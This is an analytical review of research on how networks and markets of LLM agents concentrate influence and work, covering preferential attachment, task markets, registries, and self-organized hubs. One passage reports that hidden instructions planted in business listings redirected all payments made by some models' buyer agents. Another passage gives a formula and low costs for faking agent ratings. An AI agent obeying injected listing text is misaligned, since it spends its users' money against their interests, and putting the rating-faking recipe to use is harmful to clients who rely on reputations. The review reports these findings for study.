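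An agent's role could override this order. When all the agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, Explainers became more central than Verifiers, Proponents more central than Opponents, and Comprehensive Analysts more central than Selective Analysts. The same roles generally remained more central when Zhang and Krishnamurthy gave them a weaker Gemini model and their counterparts the stronger one. They call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the invisible barriers that keep some groups of people out of top positions.

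These results are harder to interpret because the prompts told each agent the other's model and role, and asked it to decide based on which agent it judged more reliable. A stronger model may have won because it wrote better pitches or because the other agent recognized its name. Swapping the labels while keeping the models the same would separate these explanations.

The way influence is measured also favors some roles. A Verifier has to read other agents' claims to check them, so it will tend to take in more than it sends out. Its low score could reflect a sensible division of labor. "Glass ceiling" fits better if agents also ignore Verifiers that have found a mistake, which the score doesn't measure.

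### Predicting each type's share

To predict how the network would develop, Zhang and Krishnamurthy followed each type's share of all communication so far. If θ is type R's share after t steps, and Δ is its share of the communication added in the next step, then:

θ(t + 1) = θ(t) + [Δ − θ(t)] / (t + 1)

Each step changes the share less than the one before, because it adds the same amount to a growing total. The mean-field equation replaces Δ, which depends on chance and on what the agents write, with its average, F(θ):

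dθ/dτ = F(θ) − θ

Here τ is rescaled time. R's share rises when it gets a larger share of new communication than it has of past communication, and it settles where F(θ) = θ. Under the paper's assumptions there is only one such point, so the effect of early luck eventually disappears. The full version tracks six shares at once, for incoming and outgoing text, rounds and reasoning effort.

F depends on how much attention each type gives to every other type. Zhang and Krishnamurthy estimated this by training a small model on the agents' recorded choices. The forecast therefore shows the combined effect of known preferences but doesn't predict the preferences themselves.

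Zhang and Krishnamurthy compared the forecasts with simulations of 50 question-answering cases. The mean absolute error was 9.87% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini and 10.99% for the two Gemini models, so a typical forecast was fairly close. The mean squared relative errors were higher, at 10.36% and 13.23%. Squaring an error below 100% makes it smaller, so some errors must have been above 100%. These may have come early in the runs, when a share can be close to zero. They don't report how well a simpler forecast would have done, such as assuming that each share stays where it was after ten steps. That comparison matters because shares that change less with every step are fairly easy to predict.

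### How much of the effect the protocol builds in

Zhang and Krishnamurthy conclude that agents left to form their own connections develop preferential attachment. The agents didn't choose whom they met, however. The software first drew a type and then picked an agent of that type at random. For an existing agent that approaches others, the chance of drawing type R was:

chance of R = (W_R + 1.5 N_R) / (W + 1.5 N)

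W_R is the outgoing weight that R's members have accumulated, N_R is their number, and W and N are the totals across both types. At the default settings, once the network has grown, the chance is roughly 0.8 times R's share of the weight plus 0.2 times its share of the agents. If R has 60% of the weight and half the agents, its members get 58% of these opportunities to pitch. A similar formula, based on incoming weight, determined which existing agents were approached.

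The protocol thus gives prominent types more exposure whatever the agents decide. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that this rule and the agents' choices shape the hierarchy together, and they justify the rule by the limited visibility in real networks. The mean-field equation can be used to estimate how much the rule contributes. If agents had no preference between the types, each type would settle at half of the outgoing communication, so the rule doesn't create a favorite on average. But if the agents' preferences would give R 54% of each step's outgoing communication under equal exposure, the exposure rule raises R's long-run share to 60%, which makes its small lead about two and a half times as large.

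The prompts also included no link counts, so an agent that received a pitch was told the sender's role and model but had no direct way to favor prominent senders. In Bianconi and Barabási's terms, the agents' choices determined fitness, and the protocol created most of the advantage of already having links. The experiment is therefore good evidence that language models have lasting preferences for certain models and roles. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment is better evidence of a direct attraction to prominence, because its newcomers saw link counts and a random sample of members.

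The advantage also depended on an agent's type rather than its own links, so two agents of the same type were equally likely to get the next opportunity even if one had fifty links and the other had none. Zhang and Krishnamurthy found that a few individual agents ended up with many more links than a classic random graph would produce. But a classic random graph has a fixed population, while in any growing network older agents have had more time to collect links. A fairer comparison would keep the three events and the exposure rule but replace the agents' decisions with random ones. Another useful run would keep the agents' decisions but show both types equally often.

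### When central agents are right or wrong

Unequal attention is a problem only if it goes to the wrong agents. To test how much this matters, Zhang and Krishnamurthy let networks form and then froze the links. Over five rounds of communication, every agent received information from all the agents linked to it. The researchers counted how many agents gave correct answers and how many repeated false claims, and averaged the results over 50 questions.

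False claims that started with central agents spread faster and reached more of the network than those from peripheral agents, which often stayed contained. True evidence also spread better from central agents. When the more reliable agents were central, the share of correct answers rose from round to round and the share of false claims fell, but the opposite happened when the less reliable agents were central.

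Zhang and Krishnamurthy describe the direction of these changes but give no figures in the text, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They caption their chart as a comparison of networks with reliable and unreliable centers, but in the text they discuss it as a comparison of central and peripheral sources. Because all the agents in this test ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, any difference in reliability came from roles or evidence, and the test doesn't show what happens when a weaker model is at the center.

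Zhang and Krishnamurthy then tried weakening the imbalance. They subtracted an amount β from each weight of any link that carried information from an agent of the favored type to one of the other type, such as from an Explainer to a Verifier. (They call β a bias coefficient, but a higher value means less bias.) As β increased, answers became modestly more truthful in networks that favored less reliable agents and gradually less truthful in networks that favored reliable ones. The quality of answers in debates followed the same pattern.

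This supports weakening the advantage of central agents only when they are unreliable. Applying this rule requires knowing which agents are reliable, however, and an operator who knew that could route questions to them directly. The test is also weaker evidence about preferential attachment than it may seem, because β reduced the attention given to certain messages but did not change the exposure formula. Giving less attention to unreliable agents would probably improve the answers even in a network with fixed links.

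## How task markets and registries concentrate work

An agent hiring another agent it doesn't know usually has little information about it except its past jobs. In a task market, agents list their services, the market ranks the candidates for a job, and the client picks one of the top candidates. The winner completes the job and gets a rating, which raises its rank for the next job, while an equally good agent that has never won a job has no rating. This feedback loop resembles preferential attachment, with ratings in place of links.

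### How one job leads to the next

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated gig market, AI-Work, in which every step of this loop follows an explicit rule. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains a skill. The market scores each bid:

score = q^0.6 / x^0.4

Here q is the agent's reputation for that type of task, from 0 to 1, and x is its price as a share of the client's budget. The market adds some random noise to represent clients' individual tastes, then matches jobs to agents. Each completed job gets a quality score y between 0 and 1, which feeds into the agent's reputation:

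q = (r + Wa) / (r + s + W)

The agent's past quality scores add up to r, and its shortfalls (1 − y) add up to s, with older jobs counting for less. The constant a is a newcomer's default reputation, and W is the weight of that default.

Suppose a is 0.5 and W is 1. A single perfect job raises an agent's reputation from 0.5 to 0.75, and the agent can then charge 84% more than a newcomer and get the same score. If older evidence loses 15% of its weight with each new job, as in some of the simulations, a second perfect job raises the reputation only to 0.82. The first job therefore raises an agent's reputation the most, and it is also the hardest to get.

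Because this reputation is an average, it stops rising once it reflects how good the agent is. A ranking by number of completed jobs has no such limit, so a mediocre agent could keep climbing just by staying busy. In AI-Work, agents that train or lose a bid also take a benchmark test that updates their reputation, which gives them another chance to be hired. In a market without such tests, an agent that nobody hires keeps the default reputation however good it is.

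### What changes when an agent can take every job

A human contractor with a full schedule turns clients away, and newcomers get their first ratings by taking those jobs. The operator of a popular AI agent can instead run more copies of it, as long as the fees cover the computing costs. If a market offers 16 jobs per round, filling them all requires at least six agents when each can take three jobs, but only one when each can take 16.

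Chiu and colleagues found that the agents with the best reputations won a disproportionate share of jobs when this limit was high, especially if all the jobs were alike. In markets of 100 agents, the Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job but only 0.24 with 64 types. Agents had a separate reputation for each type, so they could specialize in different types.

The 100 agents were not language models and acted at random, so the market's rules can concentrate work even when agents have no strategy. The overall Gini coefficient can also be low when each type of work is monopolized by a different agent. If 64 of the 100 agents each did all the jobs of one type, and every type had the same number of jobs, the coefficient would be only 0.36. A client who needed one type of work would still depend on a single agent.

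Chiu and colleagues also had eight language models compete against two simple fixed strategies for 16 jobs per round. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15%, followed by GPT-5 with 14%. Work was hardly concentrated, since the effective number of agents was 8.9 out of 10. But no agent could take more than three jobs per round, which capped its share at 19% if all the jobs were filled. The experiment therefore doesn't show how concentrated the market would become without this limit.

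Concentration is also harder to detect because agents are easy to copy. If one owner lists 100 copies of an agent under different names, counting agents instead of owners makes one competitor look like 100.

### A market in which agents must trade

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *When Agent Markets Arrive*, studied a market in which agents could not do their own tasks. Their system, Diagon, had 25 agents with different skills from five model families. Each agent received two tasks per round and had to offer both to the others, which submitted sealed bids. The agent offering the task chose a winner based on price, reputation and proposed approach. After inspecting the result, it paid the winner between 50% and 100% of the bid, and this percentage went into both agents' public records. Every six rounds, the system retired the poorest agent and copied the richest one. The copy kept its parent's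 model and skills but started without a reputation.

After 24 rounds, the Gini coefficient for contracts won was 0.39, compared with 0.28 for the workloads of agents that did their own tasks. The coefficient for trade volume rose from about 0.3 to 0.4. The Herfindahl index spiked early and then leveled off. Versions of the paper differ on whether the market became more or less concentrated over time, so that trend is less certain than the difference between trading and working alone.

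Wealth was more equal with trade (0.33) than without it (0.42). An agent that rarely won contracts could still profit from its own tasks, because it kept the difference between a task's reward and what it paid the contractor. Work can therefore become more concentrated without income also becoming more concentrated.

Many agents that bought from another agent also sold to it. For DeepSeek agents, about 65% of trading links ran in both directions, compared with the 8% that Liu and colleagues give for a random network. This baseline may be too low. In a random network, the expected share of two-way links equals the share of all possible links that exist. Diagon's agents formed more than 300 buyer–seller pairs, about half of the 600 possible among 25 agents. If the 65% and the count of pairs both cover a whole run, chance alone would make about half of the links two-way, and much less of the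 65% could be attributed to trust between regular partners.

Model families also took on different roles without being instructed to. Some won more contracts than they posted, and others did the reverse. No family became an intermediary that took on work and resold it, though the rules made reselling difficult. A winning agent gave the job to its own temporary worker, and the round had no step for offering it to a third agent.

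### The advantage of answering first

Reputation matters less if clients accept the first offer they get. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' assistant agents buy meals or home repairs from agents that represent businesses. An assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for one.

All the models tested chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In most cases, this gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The gap was smallest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, accepting the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time.

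This bias concentrates work only if the same agents are usually first. If response times varied at random, every business would sometimes win by being first. But an operator can buy faster hardware, and a popular agent with enough of it doesn't slow down as a busy person would. Diagon removed this advantage by having posters compare sealed bids. *Magentic Marketplace* had no reputations or learning from one purchase to the next, so it shows a large advantage in single choices but not how that advantage builds up. Its models are also old by now, but *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, still requires a model to pass a check for first-proposal bias before its preferences count as measurable.

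### The registry operator's authority

In the Microsoft experiments, customers' results also depended on the list of businesses that their assistant started from. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. With a more realistic search, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list.

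Whoever runs a registry controls this list. The operator assigns no tasks, so it may not appear in the delegation graph, yet it can determine which agents get work. For capable models, being on the short list may matter more than being at the top of it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its position in the search results. The much smaller Qwen3-4B picked the third result 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

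The operator also chooses what a listing shows. When Liu and colleagues let Diagon's agents see each other's model family, trade between families collapsed. This had the largest effect of the six changes they tested. A registry could make the same change by adding one field to its listings.

The operator's strongest power is to remove agents. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry that records whether each agent is active, deprecated, retired or revoked, and whose search takes this status into account by default. This protects clients from agents known to be unsafe, but anyone who can mark an agent as revoked can also cut it off from new clients, which comes close to the authority to stop its work. Clients that have saved the agent's address can still send it tasks unless they check the registry before every call.

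Pautsch and colleagues leave open who should hold this power, but they warn against takedowns without a clear explanation. They point to npm, a registry of software packages, where a few maintainers' accounts control most packages and removing one trivial package, left-pad, disrupted thousands of projects. They also warn that agents that recommend or install one another could entrench mediocre or unsafe entries, so they would rank agents by evidence of ability rather than by popularity.

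### Concentration in real registries and payments

Data from real systems show who owns agents, who rates them and who receives payments, but not who gets the work. Xiong and colleagues measured ownership and ratings in the ERC-8004 registries up to May 2026. They also looked for Sybil reviewers, groups of accounts that appear to act together under separate identities:

| Blockchain | Gini coefficient for ownership | Agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | Reviewers flagged as Sybils | Rated agents with no other ratings |
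|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 0.73 | 58.5% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 0.13 | 12.1% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 0.71 | 54.9% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

A wallet that registers many agents does not necessarily run them. One account on Base, associated with the platform Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Influence can be concentrated even where ownership is spread evenly. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings.

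Payments look far more concentrated. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analyzed 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days. The Gini coefficients for payers, recipients and value were all above 0.98. However, 21% of the payments were fictitious, such as an account paying itself, and another 64% stayed within clusters of linked accounts. Some clusters may be the internal bookkeeping of a legitimate platform, but their payments don't show that independent clients chose the same seller. Payment counts are also easier to inflate because the companies that process the payments cover the transaction fees.

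Ling and colleagues also compared payments with listings in Coinbase's catalog of x402 services. The catalog's 25,163 listings on Base had only 811 different recipients among them, of whom 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned $10 or more. Two operators that produced listings from templates accounted for 77% of the catalog but earned only about $2,234 in total, so posting so many listings did not bring them much work.

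*Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* describes a 22-seat agent economy whose main Gini coefficient barely changed over three days in October 2026. That period is too short to tell whether a reputation loop is operating.

To measure the loop, researchers would need records of which agents appeared in each search, which one the client chose, how well it did the job and how its rank then changed. None of these studies has them. The studies also don't cover companies' private registries or the freelance sites for agents, such as ClawGig and Clawlancer, that were running by 2026.

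### Does concentration reward quality?

The case for concentration is stronger for AI agents than for people. If the best agent can take on more work at little extra cost, giving jobs to weaker agents lowers quality without relieving a shortage. In AI-Work, reputations come from performance, so better agents should tend to earn higher ones. Diagon's results support specialization more than they support a few agents winning most of the contracts. Trade raised its agents' average quality score from 0.46 to 0.55 and profit per task from $1.66 to $2.62, but the comparison was with agents working alone, who had to handle tasks outside their specialties.

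Winning work also takes different skills from doing it. Chiu and colleagues prompted some GPT-5 agents to assess their own standing, study their rivals and plan ahead. These agents won an average of 14.3% of the market each, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5 agents with a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt. Their average reputation was slightly lower, at 2.83 out of 5 compared with 2.97. Averaging reputation across task types can understate how good a specialist is, but the difference in market share came from the prompt, because both groups used the same model.

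Even honest ratings can be unreliable. In Diagon, 14% of adequate work received a payment low enough to count as a dispute. Posters from the GLM family underpaid adequate work about 17% of the time and GPT posters about 2%, so a contractor's record depended partly on which poster had hired it.

Dishonest ratings are cheap. Xiong and colleagues estimate the median cost of faking or ruining a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, so one extreme value can move a simple average anywhere. To change an average of m over n ratings to a target τ, an attacker submits:

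(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Clients can ignore impossible values, but fake ratings with plausible values also work. According to *AgentValve* (2026), one top rating lifts the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 on each blockchain, and more than 98% of ratings include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

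Some agents can attract work without fake ratings. In the Microsoft market, businesses added false awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. These tactics barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hidden instructions often redirected all payments made by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

Work is most likely to go to the better agents where clients can check the results and base their ratings on those checks. Even then, clients who keep hiring the same agents learn little about the others. A market operator could test whether the leading agents do better work by sending a small random sample of jobs to agents with few ratings and having someone grade both groups' results without knowing who produced them. If the leaders' work were no better, their position would owe more to early luck, speed or marketing than to quality.

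## How hubs, relays and roles form, and what they cost

Popularity and reputation concentrate work on agents that already have a history. Hubs can also form among new, identical agents, because no agent can read everything the others write. If a decision depends on facts spread across many agents, some agent has to collect them, and the others then depend on it. Researchers studied this problem in human organizations long before language models existed, and their work offers simple predictions about when a hub's benefits outweigh its drawbacks and how many agents it can serve.

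### Attention as a scarce resource

In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up its recipients' attention. He argued that a new unit in an organization, such as a department or a computer, saves attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015).

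The same test works for a relay among agents. Suppose n agents each write a report of L tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and every agent needs information from all the reports. If each agent reads all the others' reports, the group reads n(n − 1)L tokens in total. If one relay reads them and sends everyone else a summary of s tokens, the group reads only (n − 1)(L + s). The relay therefore saves attention whenever:

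s < (n − 1)L

A relay reduces reading only if its summary is shorter than the combined reports it replaces. For four agents with 1,000-token reports, a 500-token summary cuts total reading from 12,000 tokens to 4,500. For 100 agents, a 1,000-token summary cuts it from 9.9 million to 198,000. The savings grow quickly with group size, but so does the harm if the relay leaves out something important.

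The psychologist Alex Bavelas designed experiments on communication patterns around 1950, and Harold Leavitt ran the best-known one. Five people each held a card with several symbols and had to find the symbol that all the cards shared, using only written notes. Leavitt decided who could write to whom. In the "wheel", every note went through one person, and in the "circle", each person could write to two neighbors. Wheel groups needed fewer messages and made fewer errors, though the people at the edge enjoyed the work less. Position alone was enough to make someone look like the leader, since nearly everyone in a wheel named the person in the middle.

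Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that these communication patterns mainly affect how hard it is for a group to organize itself. Groups that had found an efficient arrangement performed about equally well whatever the pattern. If this also holds for agents, much of the overhead in a self-assembling network comes from finding a structure rather than working within it.

Limited attention also favors splitting a task into parts. Simon (1962) illustrated this in *The Architecture of Complexity* with two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts and keep having to answer the phone. After each call, Tempus has to start the watch over. Hora builds 111 stable subassemblies of about ten parts each and loses only the one in progress. If there is a 1% chance of a call each time they add a part, Tempus has to place about 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,200. An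 agent that loses its working memory halfway through a long task also has to start over, but if it delegates parts of the task and saves each result, it loses only the part in progress.

Splitting a task works best when the parts have little to do with one another. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions among their parts are "weak but not negligible", in the words of the University of Colorado lecture notes *Chapter 8*. He used "hierarchy" for any system of nested parts, and treated a boss with subordinates as a narrower case. Agents can therefore divide a task into nested parts without any agent having authority over the others.

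### How many agents one coordinator can help

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano modeled a firm as a system for getting hard problems to the people who can solve them. Workers handle the common cases and pass the others up to a manager who knows more. The manager's time then limits the number of workers. Let p be the share of cases that workers solve themselves, and h the time the manager spends on each request for help, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a case:

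span of control = 1 / [h(1 − p)]

If h is 0.25, one manager can support 20 workers who solve 80% of cases, or 80 workers who solve 95%. The formula also extends to further layers. For example, 1,600 workers who solve 80% of cases need 80 managers. If these managers solve 90% of the cases they receive, 2% of all cases remain, and eight people in the next layer can handle them.

A manager at the full span has no slack, so if requests arrive at random, the queue grows without limit. The formula also assumes that workers recognize which cases they can't solve. If they get 80% right but notice only half of their errors, the manager receives 10% of cases and the span doubles to 40. This looks more efficient only because the unnoticed errors, another 10% of cases, never reach the manager. Language models create this problem when they give wrong answers with confidence.

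A popular AI coordinator can run in several copies, so the formula gives the amount of extra work rather than a limit. Each unit of work requires h(1 − p) units of help, which adds 5% at an 80% success rate and 1.25% at 95%. The limit still applies when a decision depends on many reports at once, because a single copy has to read them all.

### Four identical agents with one message each

In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) created an artificial shortage of attention to test whether agents would organize around it. They used HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions in which a group has to choose one of three options. The facts all agents share point to a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by combining the facts each agent holds privately.

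Four copies of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, posted messages on a shared board. Each agent could open only one message from another agent, but it could transfer this right to another agent. In a typical task, each agent held one private fact, and an agent could collect the other three by using its own right and two that others had given it.

Agents transferred reading rights in 61% of runs, and in 34.5% of runs one agent collected enough rights to read every fact and became a hub. Accuracy averaged 67.7%, compared with 49.6% when the rules did not allow transfers. Hubs probably account for most of this gain. In a related test, agents that had every fact were right about 94% of the time. If hubs were equally accurate and formed on tasks of average difficulty, they would explain about 15 of the 18 percentage points. The rest could have come from agents that collected some of the missing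 facts, or from hubs forming more often on hard tasks.

The rules made a hub useful because only an agent with every private fact could post an analysis, which the software then sent to all the others without using up their reading rights. However, no rule required a hub or favored any of the four agents, so whether a hub appeared and which agent filled the role depended on the agents.

Most other models did not respond to the same rules in this way:

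| Model | Runs with a transfer | Runs with a hub | Change in accuracy from allowing transfers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.1% | 34.5% | +18.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37.2% | 4.5% | +3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.4% | 0% | +2.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1.7% | 0% | +2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8% | 0% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.4% | 0% | +2.5 |

Scarce attention alone is not enough to produce a hub. Most of the models almost never gave up their right to read. Agents running on gpt-oss-120b often did, but their transfers rarely left one agent with enough rights to read everything. Total size doesn't explain the pattern either, since gpt-oss-120b has more than four times as many parameters as the model that formed hubs. Only one model formed hubs regularly, so it is too early to say which ability or training matters.

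### Relays under a reading cap

He and colleagues also ran a version with a cap on reading rights, so that no agent could collect enough of them to read all the facts from their owners. The agents then built relays, mostly in two-level trees. One such tree works as follows:

1. Agent A opens B's message and posts a new message that contains both A's and B's facts.
2. Agent C opens A's new message and D's message.
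3. C now has all four facts after opening only two messages.

On the 56 tasks suited to this test, self-organized groups under the cap were right 68.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for groups that could forward only their own facts. The cap prevented one kind of hub, but groups still depended on individual agents, which matters if operators want to use caps as a safety measure. In the example, C still decides with the most information, and if A failed, B's facts would now be cut off as well.

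The relays in this experiment were unusually reliable because a tool copied facts word for word and the software rejected any altered line, whereas ordinary relays summarize. He and colleagues tested the difference in groups without the reading limit. Accuracy was 95.9% when agents forwarded only facts, 88.1% when they could attach comments, and 36.9% when they posted freely on a board. In the free discussions, agents drew conclusions from incomplete information, and others adopted these conclusions instead of looking for the facts they lacked. A relay that shortens its messages to save attention, as Simon's test requires, therefore must not replace the evidence with its own opinion.

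### What self-organization cost

He and colleagues express a group's token use as the number of independent agents that could have attempted the task with the same tokens. They also calculate how often at least one of those agents would have been right. This is a demanding comparison because it assumes that the right answer can be recognized among 20 attempts.

| Organization | Accuracy | Cost in independent agents | At least one independent agent right |
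|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 49.6% | 20.3 | 79.6% |
| Self-organized | 67.7% | 21.3 | 80.1% |
| Self-organized after a planning round | 82.2% | 18.3 | 78.5% |
| Designed hub | 86.3% | 11.3 | 73.3% |

All four groups did better than a majority vote among independent agents with the same number of tokens, since most agents working alone chose the wrong option. Only the designed hub clearly passed the harder test. The planning round, in which agents could agree on roles before reading, brought accuracy close to the designed hub's, but the planning group's small lead over independent agents could be due to chance.

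Self-organization thus used almost twice as many tokens as a designed hub and was less accurate. The transfers explain little of this use, because the group without them already used as many tokens as 20.3 agents. Agents in both groups had to wait before they could submit an answer, and each step of waiting used tokens. In groups with a planning round, 26% of tokens went to waiting and another 41% to other coordination, mostly negotiating transfers. Without the waiting, these groups' token use on the 56-task set would drop from that of 22.7 agents to that of 16.9 at the lowest, still well above the designed hub's.

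The model was much better at describing a good structure in advance than at finding one during a task. When He and colleagues asked it to write instructions for its own group, based only on the rules, it described the same kind of hub. Groups that followed these instructions were right 87.9% of the time and used 9.2 agents, compared with 69.0% and 23.4 agents for self-organized groups on the same tasks. This fits Guetzkow and Simon's argument that finding an arrangement is the hard part. But the gain came from fixing the structure beforehand, so the model was in effect the designer.

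The gap was even larger on DocSweep, a set of 128 questions whose answers are spread over more documents than one agent can open. Self-organized groups answered only 20.0% correctly. Their agents could claim documents on a shared board but still opened many of the same ones. A designed group, in which three agents read separate shares of the documents and a fourth combined their findings, answered 93.0% correctly. He and colleagues had selected questions that were too hard for a single agent of this kind, which favors any group that divides the reading well.

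A hub had little to collect when all the agents had the same information. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, four agents with a shared board did no better than one agent alone. An operator therefore has much more reason to use a hub when agents hold different facts or can't all read the same material.

### Roles that agents choose themselves

Dochkina's finding that agents did best when they took turns in a fixed order and chose their own roles comes from a comparison of four main protocols:

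- **Coordinator:** one agent assigned a role to each of the others, which then worked in parallel.
- **Sequential:** on its turn, each agent read all the finished work so far, then chose a role or sat out.
- **Broadcast:** agents announced the roles they intended to take, read one another's announcements and then made a final choice.
- **Shared:** all agents chose at the same time, with only a record of roles from earlier tasks to guide them.

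A different language model from the one the agents ran on scored each solution from one to four on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for practical use, and Dochkina divided the total by 16. No human checked the scores. In a pilot with eight agents, the sequential protocol scored 0.724, the coordinator 0.640, broadcast 0.510 and shared 0.503. In a later test with 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, the sequential protocol scored 0.875 and the coordinator 0.767. Groups built on DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5 showed similar differences.

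These results are weak evidence that coordinators are harmful, because the protocols gave agents different information. In the sequential protocol, each agent could build on finished work, while agents under a coordinator worked in parallel from a plan. A fairer comparison would use a coordinator that assigned roles one at a time, after each agent had read the work so far. The tasks were also synthetic, and Dochkina acknowledges that the judge may have preferred longer answers.

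The hierarchies that formed were shallow. Dochkina measured depth as the longest chain of agents that depended on one another, and found that it rose from 1.0 with four agents to 2.0 with 64. Across four levels of increasing task difficulty, the average depth was 1.22, 1.06, 1.30 and 1.56, so the hardest tasks had the deepest hierarchies, but the increase was not steady. In a separate experiment that assigned subtasks by agents' past performance, depth stayed at 1.0 at every group size. These results suggest that agents seldom build deep hierarchies on tasks of this kind, whose easier levels need only a handful of steps.

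It is less clear whether the roles lasted. Dochkina concludes that agents invented new roles for each task instead of settling into permanent ones. But the number of distinct role names was almost the same with 64 agents (5,010) as with eight (5,006), so we can learn little from it about how larger groups divided the work. Counting names can also make the same work look like two roles, such as "security analyst" and "senior security analyst".

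Dochkina contrasts this with the experiment based on past performance, in which larger groups developed more lasting specialties. This is plausible because agents that keep a record of their skills have a reason to repeat a role. But Dochkina reports the same two values, 0.75 for four agents and 0.91 for 64, as the share of unique roles in one place and as an index of role stability in another. A high value could mean that roles changed constantly under the first definition or that they lasted under the second, so these figures don't show whether specialties were more lasting in larger groups.

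How often agents sat out depended on the model: 8.6% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GLM-5. With 256 agents, about 45% were idle, and quality was no higher than with 64. Declining a task is useful if the agent really has nothing to add, much as Garicano's workers need to know when to ask for help. Dochkina treats it as a sign of a capable model and reports that GLM-5 did worse with free roles than with fixed ones in one setup. In the sequential protocol, though, GLM-5 gained about as much over the coordinator as the stronger models did. The right protocol may therefore make up for some of a weaker model's difficulty in choosing its own work. (Dochkina also proposes which decisions humans should keep, but these experiments don't test that proposal.)

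### Leaders that change with the task

Hierarchies among agents don't require language. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, used reinforcement learning to train three simulated agents to push a box around obstacles. The agents observed one another's position and speed but exchanged no messages. To measure influence, Chen and colleagues calculated how strongly each agent's actions responded to small changes in the state of each of the others:

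Dᵢ = Σⱼ (|∇ⱼᵢ| − |∇ᵢⱼ|)

Here |∇ⱼᵢ| is the sensitivity of agent j's action to agent i's state. Agent i scores high if the other agents respond strongly to it but it responds only weakly to them.

In one task, the agent that started directly behind the box had the highest score while the group pushed straight ahead. Another agent took the lead when the box had to turn between two obstacles, and the first one led again on the way to the target. Moving the target to the opposite side gave the third agent the lead during the turn. Even with the same rules, the random numbers used to start training affected whether one agent kept the lead. In three of six runs of the first task, the same agent led throughout, while in the other three the lead passed between agents.

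Chen and colleagues attribute the changes partly to the agents' "effort", or learning. But the agents had already finished training, so the changing position of the box is a simpler explanation for shifts within a run. Their test for a hierarchy is also very easy to pass. The three scores add up to zero, and any difference between them counts as a hierarchy, so some agent counts as the leader unless all three scores are exactly equal. The study is better evidence that influence depends on what the task requires than that agents have a special tendency to form hierarchies. It also doesn't test whether groups with a clear leader pushed the box better.

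### When a manager can send work back

A common way to add structure is to let one agent review the others' work. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested this with business reports about 43 laptops. Two teams reported on each laptop, both using the same models in the same roles: a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. One team's manager could reject work and demand up to two revisions, while the other's could only comment and pass the work on.

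Organization theory suggested that the team with the stronger manager would write clearer reports, because firm direction can push workers toward a definite position. Research on language models suggested the opposite, because models often give in to criticism without improving their answers.

Five language models scored the reports from 1 to 5. The flat teams' reports averaged 4.72 for usefulness, compared with 4.62 for teams with a manager who could demand revisions. The flat teams also scored about 0.09 points higher for clarity, although this result depended on which judges Agachan and colleagues included. These differences in quality were small, but the teams with the stronger manager used 51.5% more tokens and took 34% longer.

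The drafts help to explain the lower scores. The writer's first draft was about the same as the flat team's report. The second draft typically kept most of the text, added 38 words and used about two more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", per 1,000. When the manager never asked for a revision, its team's reports scored slightly higher than the flat team's, but there were only 11 such cases, too few to establish a difference. Having a manager probably didn't lower the scores by itself.

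More hedging isn't necessarily worse, especially in a report based on a few customer reviews. The evidence that hedging lowered quality comes from the model judges, and a small human check did not confirm it. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports and together preferred the flat team's in 21 of 39 choices. One favored the flat team, and the other favored the team with a manager.

Agachan and colleagues conclude that such a manager is worth having only if it can verify the work. The advice is sensible, but the experiment tests only managers who can't. The technical specifications were the one part of the reports with a clear right answer, and 85 of the 86 reports had them all correct, so a manager had almost nothing to fix there. The two managers also differed in how much they reviewed, not just in their authority. The stronger one reviewed all the work so far, and the other reviewed only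 the latest piece.

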